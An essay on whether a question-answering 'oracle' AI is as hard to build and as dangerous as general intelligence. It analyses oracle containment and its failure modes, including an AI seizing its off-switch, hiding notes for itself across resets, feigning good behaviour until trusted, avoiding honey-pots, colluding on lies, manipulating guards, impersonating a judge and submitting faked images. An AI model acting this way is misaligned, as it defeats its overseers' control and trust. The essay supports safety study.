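The strongest counter-reply comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that nobody can list in advance the subtasks needed to answer a question that requires new ideas. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (2021), he compares understanding a subject to winning a video game. Both involve many possible moves, and each move affects what comes next. A move in thinking might be to wonder whether a pattern generalizes. Early hints help a little, but whether a move was good is usually clear only in hindsight. He concludes that the only reliable way to succeed is to try things repeatedly and learn which paths work.

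Byrnes uses the term "RL-on-thoughts" for reinforcement learning in which the rewarded actions are changes to the system's own understanding. In his example, an AI helping to invent microscopes might notice a connection between lenses and an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, make learning that mathematics a temporary subgoal, and reread a textbook because it expects that to help. It would also learn which of its habits of thought are productive. Byrnes thinks a system like this would by default work out that seizing control of its off-switch would help it understand more, and would then seize control of it.

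Byrnes makes a much stronger case that the system needs to explore ideas than that it would resist being switched off. To resist, it would also need to represent itself as a machine that people can switch off, value understanding beyond the present question, and have some means of interfering. Any of these might emerge in training, but the need to explore ideas doesn't guarantee them. Kosoy, whose research program the post discusses, agreed that this kind of learning involves rewarding thoughts and said she was trying to formalize it. She did not think this undermined her approach, which aims for mathematical guarantees about a system's performance. Byrnes marked his confidence in the post as low.

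He returned to the subject in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), where "ASI" means artificial superintelligence. He argues that only two things can explain an AI's impressive feats. One is consequentialism, in which the system has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. The other is imitation of people, which he thinks accounts for almost all of language models' abilities. Imitation doesn't make a system ruthless, because most people aren't ruthless, but he expects imitation to fail on tasks far beyond what people have already written.

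If Byrnes is right, a universal oracle that answers like a well-read adult could get most of its ability from imitation, but one that answers far better than any expert would need consequentialism. Byrnes also says he is happy for ruthless consequentialist systems to play chess or design chips, so in his view pursuing an objective is not enough to make a system dangerous, and the danger also depends on what the objective covers.

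A commenter on the post objected that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language model training, so it is less clear that the models' abilities come mostly from imitation. The commenter also suggested that a system that starts by imitating people might keep humanlike goals as it becomes more capable than they are. This seems possible, and a very capable oracle would then be an agent, but not a ruthless one.

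In the discussion under another of his posts, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (March 2026), Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, along with everything that depends on it, and then putting several linear algebra textbooks in the model's prompt. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. It processes each new token through a fixed number of layers, and its parameters never change, so in his view it starts from scratch with the textbooks every time. A person would spend weeks on the books and come to understand them as their brain changed.

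The main reply was that the model can write notes to itself. If it works out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation that its early layers can use immediately, and build on that to reach the next idea. Reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that suit it and to detect when one isn't working. Byrnes answered that such notes are just like more pages of a textbook. Nobody had run the experiment, and his supporting evidence included mathematicians' reports that language models had not produced useful new concepts. Models have since proved much harder theorems, which weakens that evidence, although a proof can be new without introducing a new concept.

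The question of agency hardly depends on who is right about the notes, because a model that writes explanations for itself, notices when they fail and tries others is exploring, and so is a system that updates its parameters as it studies. *Reinforcement learning agency and taste* (May 2026) likewise treats learning as exploration guided by an internal evaluator, the system's own learned sense of which attempts are promising. Exploration helps if it improves that evaluator faster than errors compound. The post uses this to explain why models have advanced steadily in proving theorems and coding but lagged in writing and in long-term research taste, for which it considers agency the key factor. An oracle would need some of that taste to answer a question like "Which line of research is most likely to prevent floods?"

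### Taking choices away

Designers can allow an oracle some exploration while removing other choices. They could limit it to a stored copy of the web, erase its notes after each answer, and have ordinary code end the search after a set number of queries. In Wang's terms, this removes the changing environment and the hidden state that lasts between questions, so the oracle directs its own work only within a single answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* goes further and proposes Scientist AI, which would derive experiments from a predictor's probabilities, without a goal-seeking agent to choose them.

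Each restriction makes the oracle less useful. A stored copy of the web won't contain this morning's river level, and an oracle that keeps no memory between questions has to study the town's records again each time. Limited to three searches, the oracle in the opening example would have found the newspaper report, the river record and the drawings, and told the council that the wall was high enough.

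## Is answering every question as hard as general intelligence?

A universal oracle can be compared with general intelligence by testing whether a solution to one problem converts easily into a solution to the other, as with other claims of AI-completeness. This is a better test than the three demands, which don't settle the comparison by themselves. If a short program could turn any universal oracle into a general agent, building the oracle would be nearly as hard as building the agent, because anyone who had the oracle would have almost finished the agent. If a general agent could also be easily used as an oracle, the two problems would be about equally hard.

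### From oracle to agent

The short program is a loop. It gives the oracle a goal and a record of events so far, asks what to do next, carries out the answer, adds the result to the record and asks again. Programmers use the term "scaffold" for code like this, which controls when to call a model and what to do with its output.

Even an oracle that only answers yes or no would be enough to produce a plan. Suppose a town council needs a flood plan that keeps the market square dry. The plan has 20 steps with two options at each, such as opening or closing a particular gate, so there are $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible plans. A program first asks the oracle, "Is there a successful plan that begins with opening the first gate?" If the answer is yes, the program chooses to open the gate. If the answer is no, it chooses to close the gate, because any successful plan must begin that way. It then asks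 the same question about the second gate, given the first choice, and so on. After 20 questions it has a complete plan, which works if any plan does.

The program needs only twenty questions to search about a million plans because the oracle does the searching. The first question covers 524,288 plans, and an oracle that knew nothing about gates except how to test a plan might have to test them all before it could answer no. The second question covers 262,144 plans, and so on down to one plan for the last. Together, the twenty questions could take 1,048,575 tests, one fewer than the number of plans. To answer with fewer tests, the oracle would have to understand how the gates work.

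Answering a question about a Rubik's Cube can take a lot of understanding. In 2010 Tomas Rokicki and colleagues proved, using about 35 years of processor time, that each of the cube's 43 quintillion positions can be solved in at most 20 moves. Fast human solvers use around 50 or 60 moves, and nobody reliably finds the shortest solutions by intuition. Programs find them by using the cube's mathematical structure. An oracle asked for a 20-move solution would have to contain such a program or be able to write one.

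The loop therefore works only because a universal oracle has to answer questions about what to do, and answering them requires it to plan. A system that answered every question about history and chemistry but none about plans wouldn't be universal, but it might be very useful and much easier to build.

A fixed plan also ignores what happens along the way. Suppose the council sees after each step whether the water has risen or fallen. A full plan must then specify a choice for every possible sequence of readings. That takes 1,048,575 choices, and the number of such plans has more than 300,000 digits. The loop doesn't need a full plan because it waits for each reading and then asks which option now gives the best chance of keeping the square dry. It still asks only 20 questions, but each is harder because the answer depends on how the council will respond to later readings. The loop also needs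 sensors, equipment and answers that arrive in time.

### From agent to oracle

Using a general intelligence to answer questions seems trivial, since people can simply ask it. In June 2025, Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* that the behavior of a sufficiently capable agent determines an accurate predictive model of its surroundings, even if nobody has trained the agent to answer questions.

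The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, where the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out permanent damage. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't act at random. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "start the pump, then return to the gate", or a choice between such sequences. On every goal with up to $n$ subgoals in sequence, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible.

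An observer recovers the model by giving the agent either-or goals and watching its first move. Suppose an agent operates the council's pump, and pressing the start button works 70% of the time. The observer asks for ten presses, with the pump off before each. The agent must first turn a dial left, in which case it succeeds if at most six presses work, or right, in which case it succeeds if more than six work. The chance of at most six is 35%, so a perfect agent turns right. When the observer moves the dividing line to seven, the chance of at most seven is 62%, and the agent turns left. The observer can infer from this switch that the median number of successes is seven, so the probability that a press works is between about 65% and 74%.

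Longer sequences narrow the range, and repeating the procedure for every state and action yields the whole model. Richens and colleagues proved that the error satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $P$ is the true probability of some change of state and $\hat P$ is the recovered estimate. For $P = 0.7$ and an agent that does as well as possible on goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 6.5 percentage points. For goals of up to 10,001 subgoals it is at most 0.65 points. If the agent's chance of success is only half the best possible, the bound for 101 subgoals rises to 9.2 points.

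Richens and colleagues also tried the procedure on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, provided their chance of success is more than half the best possible. The goals refer to the true state, so an agent might achieve one without being able to tell, which Cifuentes points out is odd. If the goals referred only to the agent's observations, the agent could do as well as possible without knowing the world behind them.

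The recovered model lacks several things that an oracle would need. Its figures for rare events may be badly wrong. For an event that happens once in a thousand times, the error bound at 101 subgoals is about 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the event's probability, so the agent might in effect treat the collapse of a flood wall as impossible. When two things change together, the model also doesn't settle which causes the other. The agent's behavior contains the information in the model, but the agent may not use it to plan and may be unable to put it into words. Cognitive Medium's point about the program that only translates mathematics books applies here too.

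Agents with only immediate goals are an exception to the theorem. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the probabilities through its behavior. To choose the better of two buttons, it must identify which is more likely to work, but it doesn't need to estimate how likely. A forecasting oracle may also take only one step, but it has to estimate the probability because that is the answer it gives.

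Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Builders who train behavior directly therefore still need a system that represents the state of the world.

### What an agent with one goal can ignore

An agent with a single fixed goal can get by with much less. A planning agent uses its model to estimate the value of each state, meaning the total reward it can expect from there, with later rewards counting for less. One standard way to improve the estimate is the Bellman update:

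$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = E\left[r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S')\right]$$

Here $v$ is the current estimate, $A$ is the action that policy $\pi$ chooses in state $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, $S'$ is the next state, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) calls two models value equivalent for a given set of policies and value estimates if they produce the same updates. The agent can then plan equally well with either model, no matter how much the models differ otherwise.

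Suppose an agent has two possible actions in a very small town, where the square is wet or dry and the library is open or closed. The town therefore has four possible states. A full model needs three numbers for each state and action, since the probabilities of the four next states add up to 1, for a total of 4 × 2 × 3 = 24 numbers. If the agent's only goal is a dry square, and the library has no effect on the water, it needs only the probability that the square will be dry next, which takes at most eight numbers. The model can be wrong about everything else. An oracle that might be asked about the library needs all 24 numbers.

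Grimm and colleagues argue that this principle underlies the success of systems such as MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and video games. Its model predicted only quantities useful for choosing moves, such as rewards and values. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) notes that classical methods, by contrast, learn a model without regard to its eventual use, so they may devote capacity to irrelevant details.

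A universal oracle may therefore have to know more about the world than a very capable agent with one goal, but not necessarily more than a general intelligence. Grimm and colleagues also proved that the set of acceptable models shrinks as the number of policies and value estimates grows, until only the true model is left. An agent that must be ready for any goal therefore needs much the same knowledge of the world as an oracle that must be ready for any question.

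### The ideal predictor and the ideal agent

Theorists have also compared prediction with action for machines that have unlimited time. Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is the ideal predictor. It considers every computer program whose output begins with the data so far, $x$, and gives each a weight that halves with every extra bit of length:

$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\ \text{begins with}\ x} 2^{-|p|}$$

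Here $U(p)$ is the output of program $p$ and $|p|$ is its length in bits, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The predicted probability that $a$ comes next is $M(xa)/M(x)$.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, applies the same kind of weighting to programs that respond to actions. It considers the possible sequences of actions and responses, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

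Neither Solomonoff's ideal predictor nor AIXI is computable, because some of the programs they consider run forever without producing more output, and no general method can identify them all. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines how far from computable each one is. A quantity is limit computable if some program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right value, even if nobody can tell when the guesses are close. Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but AIXI as Hutter originally defined it is not.

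The difference comes from two technicalities. First, two actions may have exactly the same value, and it can be very hard to establish the tie, even though either action would be a fine choice. Second, Hutter's definition of value over an infinite future considers only futures in which the agent survives forever. Leike and Hutter replaced it with a definition that works one step at a time, and let the agent fall slightly short of the best value. The resulting version of AIXI is limit computable. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), adds that the step-by-step definition is the one that correctly maximizes expected reward. But some versions of Solomonoff's predictor are not limit computable, including one that excludes programs whose output eventually stops.

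In this idealized setting, nearly perfect action is no harder than prediction by this classification. But the classification is very coarse, and doesn't distinguish a second of computing from a billion years. Leike and Hutter cite a finer result that supports a similar conclusion. When part of the state is hidden, deciding whether any policy can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. This is true even if the actions only gather information and can't change the hidden state. Choosing what to look up can therefore be as hard, in the worst case, as planning to change the world.

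The two ideals, Solomonoff induction and AIXI, differ most in how well they learn. If a predictor that knew the true probabilities would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff induction makes at most $E$ plus a term that grows with $\sqrt{E}$. AIXI has no such guarantee. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that it can fail to learn the best behavior no matter how long it runs, because it may stop trying alternatives too early.

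### What acting adds

A predictor usually learns the right answer whatever it predicted. If the oracle forecasts a dry week and the square floods, it learns that it should have forecast a flood. An agent that opens a gate sees the result of opening it, but not what would have happened if the gate had stayed shut. It has to explore, sometimes taking an action that looks worse to find out what that action does.

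An agent also has to recover from its own errors. A wrong answer on a test doesn't change the next question, but a wrong action can put the agent in a situation unlike any in its training. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of error at each of 100 steps. If the steps are separate questions, it makes 0.1 errors on average. If one error makes every later step wrong, the average rises to about five. A system can therefore do well on tests of separate questions and still be too unreliable for long projects.

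Physical control also requires speed. A robot hand may need corrections many times a second, so an oracle that takes a minute to answer couldn't guide one in real time, however good its answers were. It might still write a control program in advance.

Most of these demands can be turned into questions. "What should we try first?" is a question about exploration, and "The gate has jammed, so what now?" is a question about recovery. A universal oracle would have to answer such questions well. An oracle trained only on other people's records might answer them badly, because those records contain few examples of the unusual situations that its own bad advice would create.

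### What watching cannot teach

Some questions can't be answered from records of what happened. Suppose the council's records show that the square floods on 30% of days when the pump runs and 1% of days when it doesn't. If the operator has always run the pump when the river was high, and never otherwise, we can't tell from the records whether the high river causes the floods or a fault in the pump drives water into the square. Leaving the pump off on some high-river days would settle the question.

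The causal hierarchy theorem generalizes this point. As Bellot and colleagues explain, it implies that data without interventions can't by themselves establish how a system behaves under an intervention. Such data can still narrow the possibilities. In the earlier medical example, where two causal models fitted the same records, the second treatment might be anywhere from 40 percentage points worse than the first to 80 points better. Without any records, the range would be from 100 points worse to 100 points better.

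A general agent with the same records would be stuck too, until it ran an experiment. An oracle can also learn from experiments if people run them, and its training text already contains reports of many, including medical trials. But it has to wait for someone to run each new one. The delay matters little for a three-year drug trial, but a lot for a skill that takes ten thousand quick attempts to learn.

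### The record so far

By late 2026, AI systems did far better on some tests of answering questions than on tests of paid work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a world expert a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, answered 49 correctly, for under $3 each on average. Without web access it still scored 92%, which suggests it had memorized much of the literature.

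Scores were at first much lower on the best-known test of paid work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, gave AI agents real freelance projects, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. The test has 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis, and they had taken professionals more than 6,000 hours in total (Epoch AI, *Remote Labor Index*).

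Scores have since risen quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese press report on those results, the new scaffold included a critic that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported 41.3% for the new model and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

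Anthropic's results also include other tests, which complicate the picture:

| Test | What the system does | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answers expert questions | 57.2% | 74.2% |
| OSWorld 2.1, partial set | Operates a computer | 79.5% | 89.3% |
| RoboDojo Sim | Controls a simulated robot | 29.8% | 64.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Completes freelance projects | 20.8% | 41.3% |

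Both models did better at operating a computer than at answering the exam's questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to explore to find out what to do. Answering can seem ahead of acting, or behind it, depending on which two tests are compared.

### Long questions and long projects

The physics calculations and the freelance projects take people similar amounts of time. According to 新智元, the median project took a professional 11.5 hours, not much more than an expert's working day. But the Center for AI Safety found that the time a project took people was a poor guide to whether AI could complete it. A physics calculation has a definite answer, and the researchers chose problems whose answers were easy to verify. Freelance projects must meet many requirements, some visual, and one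 obvious flaw can make the result unacceptable.

Even marking the projects is difficult. In the July tests, an automated judge overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. On one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a judge could detect this only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape. Progress on such work started later than progress in mathematics, perhaps partly because there was no reliable reward signal.

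*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) allows a closer comparison within one field. It contains 56 tasks based on physicists' own research projects, which took an average of about 270 days each. An agent gets a brief like one a senior researcher might give at the start of a project, and has ten hours to review the literature, plan and carry out the research, and write a paper. GPT-6 Astra passed in 23.2% of its attempts, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed in 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra's numerical results were correct in 39.3% of attempts, but many of those attempts failed some other essential requirement.

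Physicists then examined 168 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts, made at a slightly lower effort setting. A lack of rigor in the reasoning contributed to 48% of the failures, poor physical intuition to 34% and weak use of the literature to 27%, with some failures counted in more than one group. Mistakes in physics were not the main problem. In a typical lapse in rigor, the model checked a result with a method that relied on the same wrong assumption, so the check could not reveal the mistake.

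The agents in this test run code and simulations, but they deliver numbers and a paper, as an oracle would if asked to investigate the same question. Both of GPT-6 Astra's scores therefore measure question answering, and they drop from 98% on short, precise questions to 23% on long, open ones. Many freelance projects are similar, because the client receives a file that an oracle could give as its answer. The Remote Labor Index therefore partly tests how well a system answers very long questions.

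Length alone doesn't explain the failures. Chandra and colleagues noted that AI agents had solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, but had made no comparable breakthrough in theoretical physics. They suggested that physicists start calculating only after they have constructed a theory, asked the right question about it and turned that question into something they can calculate. There is no simple way to check those earlier stages, whereas a computer can check a proof.

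A fairer test would have a system attempt a project, have a competent person attempt the same project by following the system's complete instructions, and compare the results. If the person regularly succeeded where the system failed, the system would be better at explaining how to do the projects than at doing them. Current scores can't show this. GPT-6 Astra fails most of the freelance projects, but it also fails most of the open-ended physics questions, so it isn't an example of a universal oracle that lacks general intelligence.

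## Why was an oracle expected to be safer, and how was it to be contained?

Even if a universal oracle is as hard to build as general intelligence, there may be good reason to build the oracle first, because a machine that only answers questions has fewer ways to do harm. A system that runs a town's flood gates can cause a flood by opening the wrong one, while an oracle that is wrong about the gates does no damage until somebody acts on its answer.

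The person who acts on the answer is another safeguard. The town's engineer can compare a plan with the drawings, ask for a different plan, or reject it. Bostrom thought this favored oracles over genies. *Superintelligence 15* summarizes his argument that owners who intend to confine a genie tightly may do better to deny it access to the world and ask it for blueprints instead of actions. He also thought an oracle might be useful even if its goals differed from its owners'.

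The goal also looks simpler, since "answer accurately and stay in the box" is a short instruction, whereas nobody has managed to write down everything that people value.

Grace points out a limit to human checking. She was writing about genies that describe their plans before acting, but her point also applies to an oracle's plans. A large plan has too many consequences for anyone to read about, so the machine has to summarize them, and it can warn people about a consequence only if it knows they might object. If it is wrong about what they value without knowing it, its summary may leave out a consequence that would have made them reject the plan.

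### Keeping the machine in its box

In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed the methods for controlling an oracle and called the review a "generally discouraging exercise".

Every oracle was to be physically isolated. It would run in a guarded room on a computer with no network connection and no machinery to control, and it would exchange text with its operators through a single channel. This would stop it from copying itself elsewhere or operating equipment. But designers can block only the escape routes they think of. A computer's circuits give off faint radio waves, for example, and a very capable system might find a use for them. The text channel also has to stay open, or the oracle can't answer anything. In 2026 Anthropic, Google and Meta each confirmed that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests.

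Operators can also reset the oracle after each answer to the state it was in before the question, so that it can't learn from one conversation how to manipulate people in the next. But resetting doesn't prevent a single answer from doing harm, and the operators still remember earlier answers. If the council pastes Monday's answer into Tuesday's question, the oracle can read what it wrote on Monday, including anything it put there for its own later use.

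A third method is to run the oracle inside a virtual world and ask it only about that world. An oracle that doesn't know people exist can't plan to manipulate them. But the more useful the virtual world is, the more it reveals about the real world. To learn about its own river, the council would need a simulated river that behaves like the real one, with a similar town beside it. The oracle might also learn about its designers by examining its own code. If it worked out that it was in a simulation, it could behave well until somebody trusted it with real questions.

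### Controlling what it wants

Other methods are meant to give the oracle safe motives. A rule such as "don't harm anyone" relies on human concepts that are hard to program. Location and time are easier because a program can measure them. Designers might therefore try to limit the oracle's goals to what happens inside its room during the next hour, which would give it no reason to take over computers elsewhere or make plans for next year.

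The rule's scope is hard to define. Suppose the oracle writes a program and the council runs it next week in another building. A rule that applies only to the original machine wouldn't restrict the new program. But a rule that forbids every effect outside the room would also forbid answers, because the purpose of an answer is to have an effect outside.

Training by feedback requires no written rules, and it discourages any misbehavior the owners can see. But an oracle whose goal is to give good answers will behave the same as one whose goal is to get rewards, as long as good answers are the only way to get them. The second oracle would seize control of the reward if it could. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, a model did something similar on a small scale when it learned to impersonate its judge.

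Armstrong had also developed a more mathematical method, called utility indifference, which adjusts the oracle's goal so that it doesn't care whether some particular event happens. Suppose the event is somebody reading the answer. The oracle expects a score of 10 if somebody reads it and 4 if a program deletes it unread, so it has a reason to sabotage the deletion program. The designers therefore add 6 points whenever the answer goes unread. If $p$ is the chance that somebody reads it, the expected score is

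$$10p + (4+6)(1-p) = 10$$

Changing $p$ no longer gains the oracle anything. But its score may still depend on what happens after somebody reads the answer. If a manipulative answer would score 15 when read, the oracle would prefer to give that one. A later design, the counterfactual oracle, deals with this by scoring only answers that nobody reads. The method also covers only events the designers have thought of, and it requires a goal they can write down and edit, which today's trained networks don't have.

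### Catching it out

A honey-pot is bait for an oracle that might try to escape, such as a network connection that looks unguarded but sets off an alarm. If the oracle tries to use it, the owners learn that the oracle is dangerous before it reaches a real network.

A clever oracle may leave a connection alone because it suspects a trap. Suppose it gains 10 points by escaping and loses 90 if caught. If it assigns probability $t$ to the connection being a trap, trying to escape gains it points on average only when $10(1-t) > 90t$, or when $t$ is below 10%. An oracle that doesn't try may therefore be either harmless or cautious. Making it indifferent to getting caught would, if it worked, remove the 90-point loss, and the oracle should then try any connection that might be real.

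Owners could also put the same question to several isolated oracles and compare the answers. This would expose many ordinary mistakes and any lies that differ between oracles. It works less well if similar training has given the oracles the same faults. Oracles with similar aims might also work out which lie the others would tell, and tell the same one. When the answers differ, people still have to choose one, and they may choose the most convincing answer rather than the correct one.

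Using several methods together is clearly better than relying on one. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* counts the many available layers of precaution as an advantage of oracles. But extra layers add little if they all fail for the same reason, and nearly all of these methods let text reach a person who may act on it.

### Choosing the questions

Owners also control what they ask the oracle. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom recommended questions with answers that people can check, and favored narrow technical subjects over questions about people. To answer questions about people, the oracle would need a model of them, which would also help it manipulate them.

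The council could follow this advice by asking how thick the flood wall must be, but not how to win the residents' support for building it. This would make the oracle safer by making it less universal. The advice would be hard to apply consistently, because so many useful questions are partly about people.

### Acting through answers

The central objection to containment is that an oracle can affect the world through its answers. An oracle with channels for questions and answers is not causally isolated at all, according to LessWrong. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) expected most oracles to have a motive to gain more control by manipulating their users through the content of their answers, and thought that highly intelligent ones might be very good at it.

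*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* names three dangers that remain even when an oracle can only answer questions: traps, social engineering and dependence. A trap might be a flood gate design with a hidden flaw. Social engineering means getting people to do something they shouldn't, such as connecting the machine to a network. Dependence can be dangerous even without hostile intent, because a council that relies on its oracle for twenty years may no longer employ an engineer who could recognize a bad answer.

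The danger of manipulation depends on whether the oracle has any reason to manipulate people and on how easily text can change what people do. The second question is easier to study.

### Yudkowsky's games

In 2002 Yudkowsky devised a role-playing game for people who were sure they could refuse to release a confined AI. He played the AI, and they played the gatekeeper. The two players talked in a private text chat for at least two hours. If the gatekeeper still refused at the end, Yudkowsky had to pay $10 in the first game and $20 in the second. Both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, winning the first and losing the other two.

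Yudkowsky then published rules for others to follow. The player acting as the AI cannot offer real money, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release the AI doesn't count. The gatekeeper has to keep talking until the time is up. Neither player may reveal what was said unless both agree.

The secrecy makes the games weak evidence, because nobody else can examine what persuaded the gatekeepers or judge whether it would have worked on other people. There were only five games, all with the same persuader, and nothing terrible would have happened if a gatekeeper gave in. The rules also help the AI's player, who decides the results of any tests in the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI's player can announce one, and it works within the game. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Even if the five games had been a fair sample,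 three wins would be compatible with any long-run success rate from about 15% to 95%.

The games do show that someone confident of refusing can change their mind within a few hours. Even a low success rate could matter. If an AI had a 1% chance of persuading its guard in each conversation, and the conversations were independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred conversations would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

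### Measured persuasion

Researchers have since studied persuasion by AI under much better conditions. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rate it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. They moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about an unrelated subject did. The AI systems moved it 4.6 points further still.

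AI's advantage in persuasion extended to actions. In a separate experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to an AI raised it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage over human debaters seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply. In the first two experiments, the AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against an AI. This somewhat supports limiting the length of an oracle's answers.

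People were very bad at noticing false claims, which is discouraging for anyone relying on a human reader. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with how much people felt that their partner had "lied or made things up". Inaccurate claims were also about as persuasive as accurate ones.

The changes in opinion mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would hinder an oracle that needed to keep people persuaded, but it would offer little protection if a single approval of a bad plan were enough.

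A manipulative oracle might hide its attempts to persuade. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested hidden persuasion on 3,160 people using a general-purpose chatbot. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into a conversation. Support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7, so there may have been no effect on this measure. Support moved by 21 points in another group, who used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the subject.

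The hidden arguments had little effect partly because the chatbot had few chances to make them. Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested topics to encourage relevant conversations, but basic income never came up for 40% of the group.

An oracle's hidden persuasion could be more effective than this. An oracle would have the same difficulty turning conversations about the weather toward basic income, but when the council asks about its flood wall, the wall is already the subject. Another experiment by Velez and colleagues is closer to this case. They paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed either to present social media favorably or to give a balanced view. The favorable chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one. For basic income, the shift was 0.03 for eight weeks of hidden persuasion and 0.36 for the open conversation.

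Neither study tested whether an AI can persuade a trained guard to break a rule, which is probably harder than changing someone's opinion of a policy. In both studies, people told the models to persuade, so the results measure ability and don't show whether an oracle would have a motive to persuade anyone. But the results make it hard to argue that text is harmless because the reader can always say no.

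### An oracle that only proves theorems

One way to keep an oracle from persuading people is to show them only whether its answer is correct. Suppose people write a mathematical statement in a formal language and give it to a sealed-off oracle, which looks for a proof. A small, well-tested program checks the proof, outputs 1 if every step is valid and 0 otherwise, then destroys the proof without showing it to anyone. The program releases its result at a fixed time, so the oracle can't use delays to send a message.

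If the checker has no bugs and the axioms are consistent, the oracle can't get a 1 for a false statement, because no valid proof exists. It can mislead only by withholding a proof, which produces a 0. Its owners can therefore trust a 1 without knowing the oracle's goals, because the checker has verified the proof. A 0 means only that the checker didn't receive a valid proof.

According to Arbital, people might be able to build such an oracle safely, but it is unclear how it would "save the world". To use it, people must already know which theorem they want proved, and working that out is often the difficult part. They could have the oracle suggest theorems, but that would give it much more influence. Choosing one theorem out of a million conveys about 20 bits of information, and a series of such choices could steer a whole field of research.

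A theorem-proving oracle can still be useful. The council could ask it to prove that the program controlling its flood gates can never open two gates at once. But people would have to decide that opening two gates was the danger to rule out, and describe the gates correctly in the formal statement. They also couldn't ask the oracle whether residents would accept a higher wall. The theorem-proving oracle is safe largely because its answers are so limited, so its safety doesn't carry over to a universal oracle.

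### Does a safe oracle need human values?

In *A taxonomy of Oracle AIs*, Muehlhauser (2012) argued that proposed oracles tend to be either unsafe or FAI-complete, meaning as hard to make safe as an AI that shares humane values (a Friendly AI, or FAI). According to LessWrong, an oracle that has goals is safe only if they are fully compatible with human goals, because a very intelligent system could have a large effect on the world even through a narrow channel. Ensuring this compatibility would take a full specification of human values, and anyone who had one could build a Friendly AI directly.

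For example, the council might ask, "What is the surest way to keep the market square dry?" A correct answer might be to divert the river through the next village. The council could add "without flooding anyone else", but the next plan might poison the drinking water. To answer any such question acceptably, the oracle has to account for what people would object to, including things they forgot to mention.

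The argument is persuasive if an oracle must be completely safe however people use it. Under a less demanding standard, the machine needs the values only to avoid harms that people reading its answers wouldn't notice. The engineer, for example, would reject the plan to flood the village as soon as she read it.

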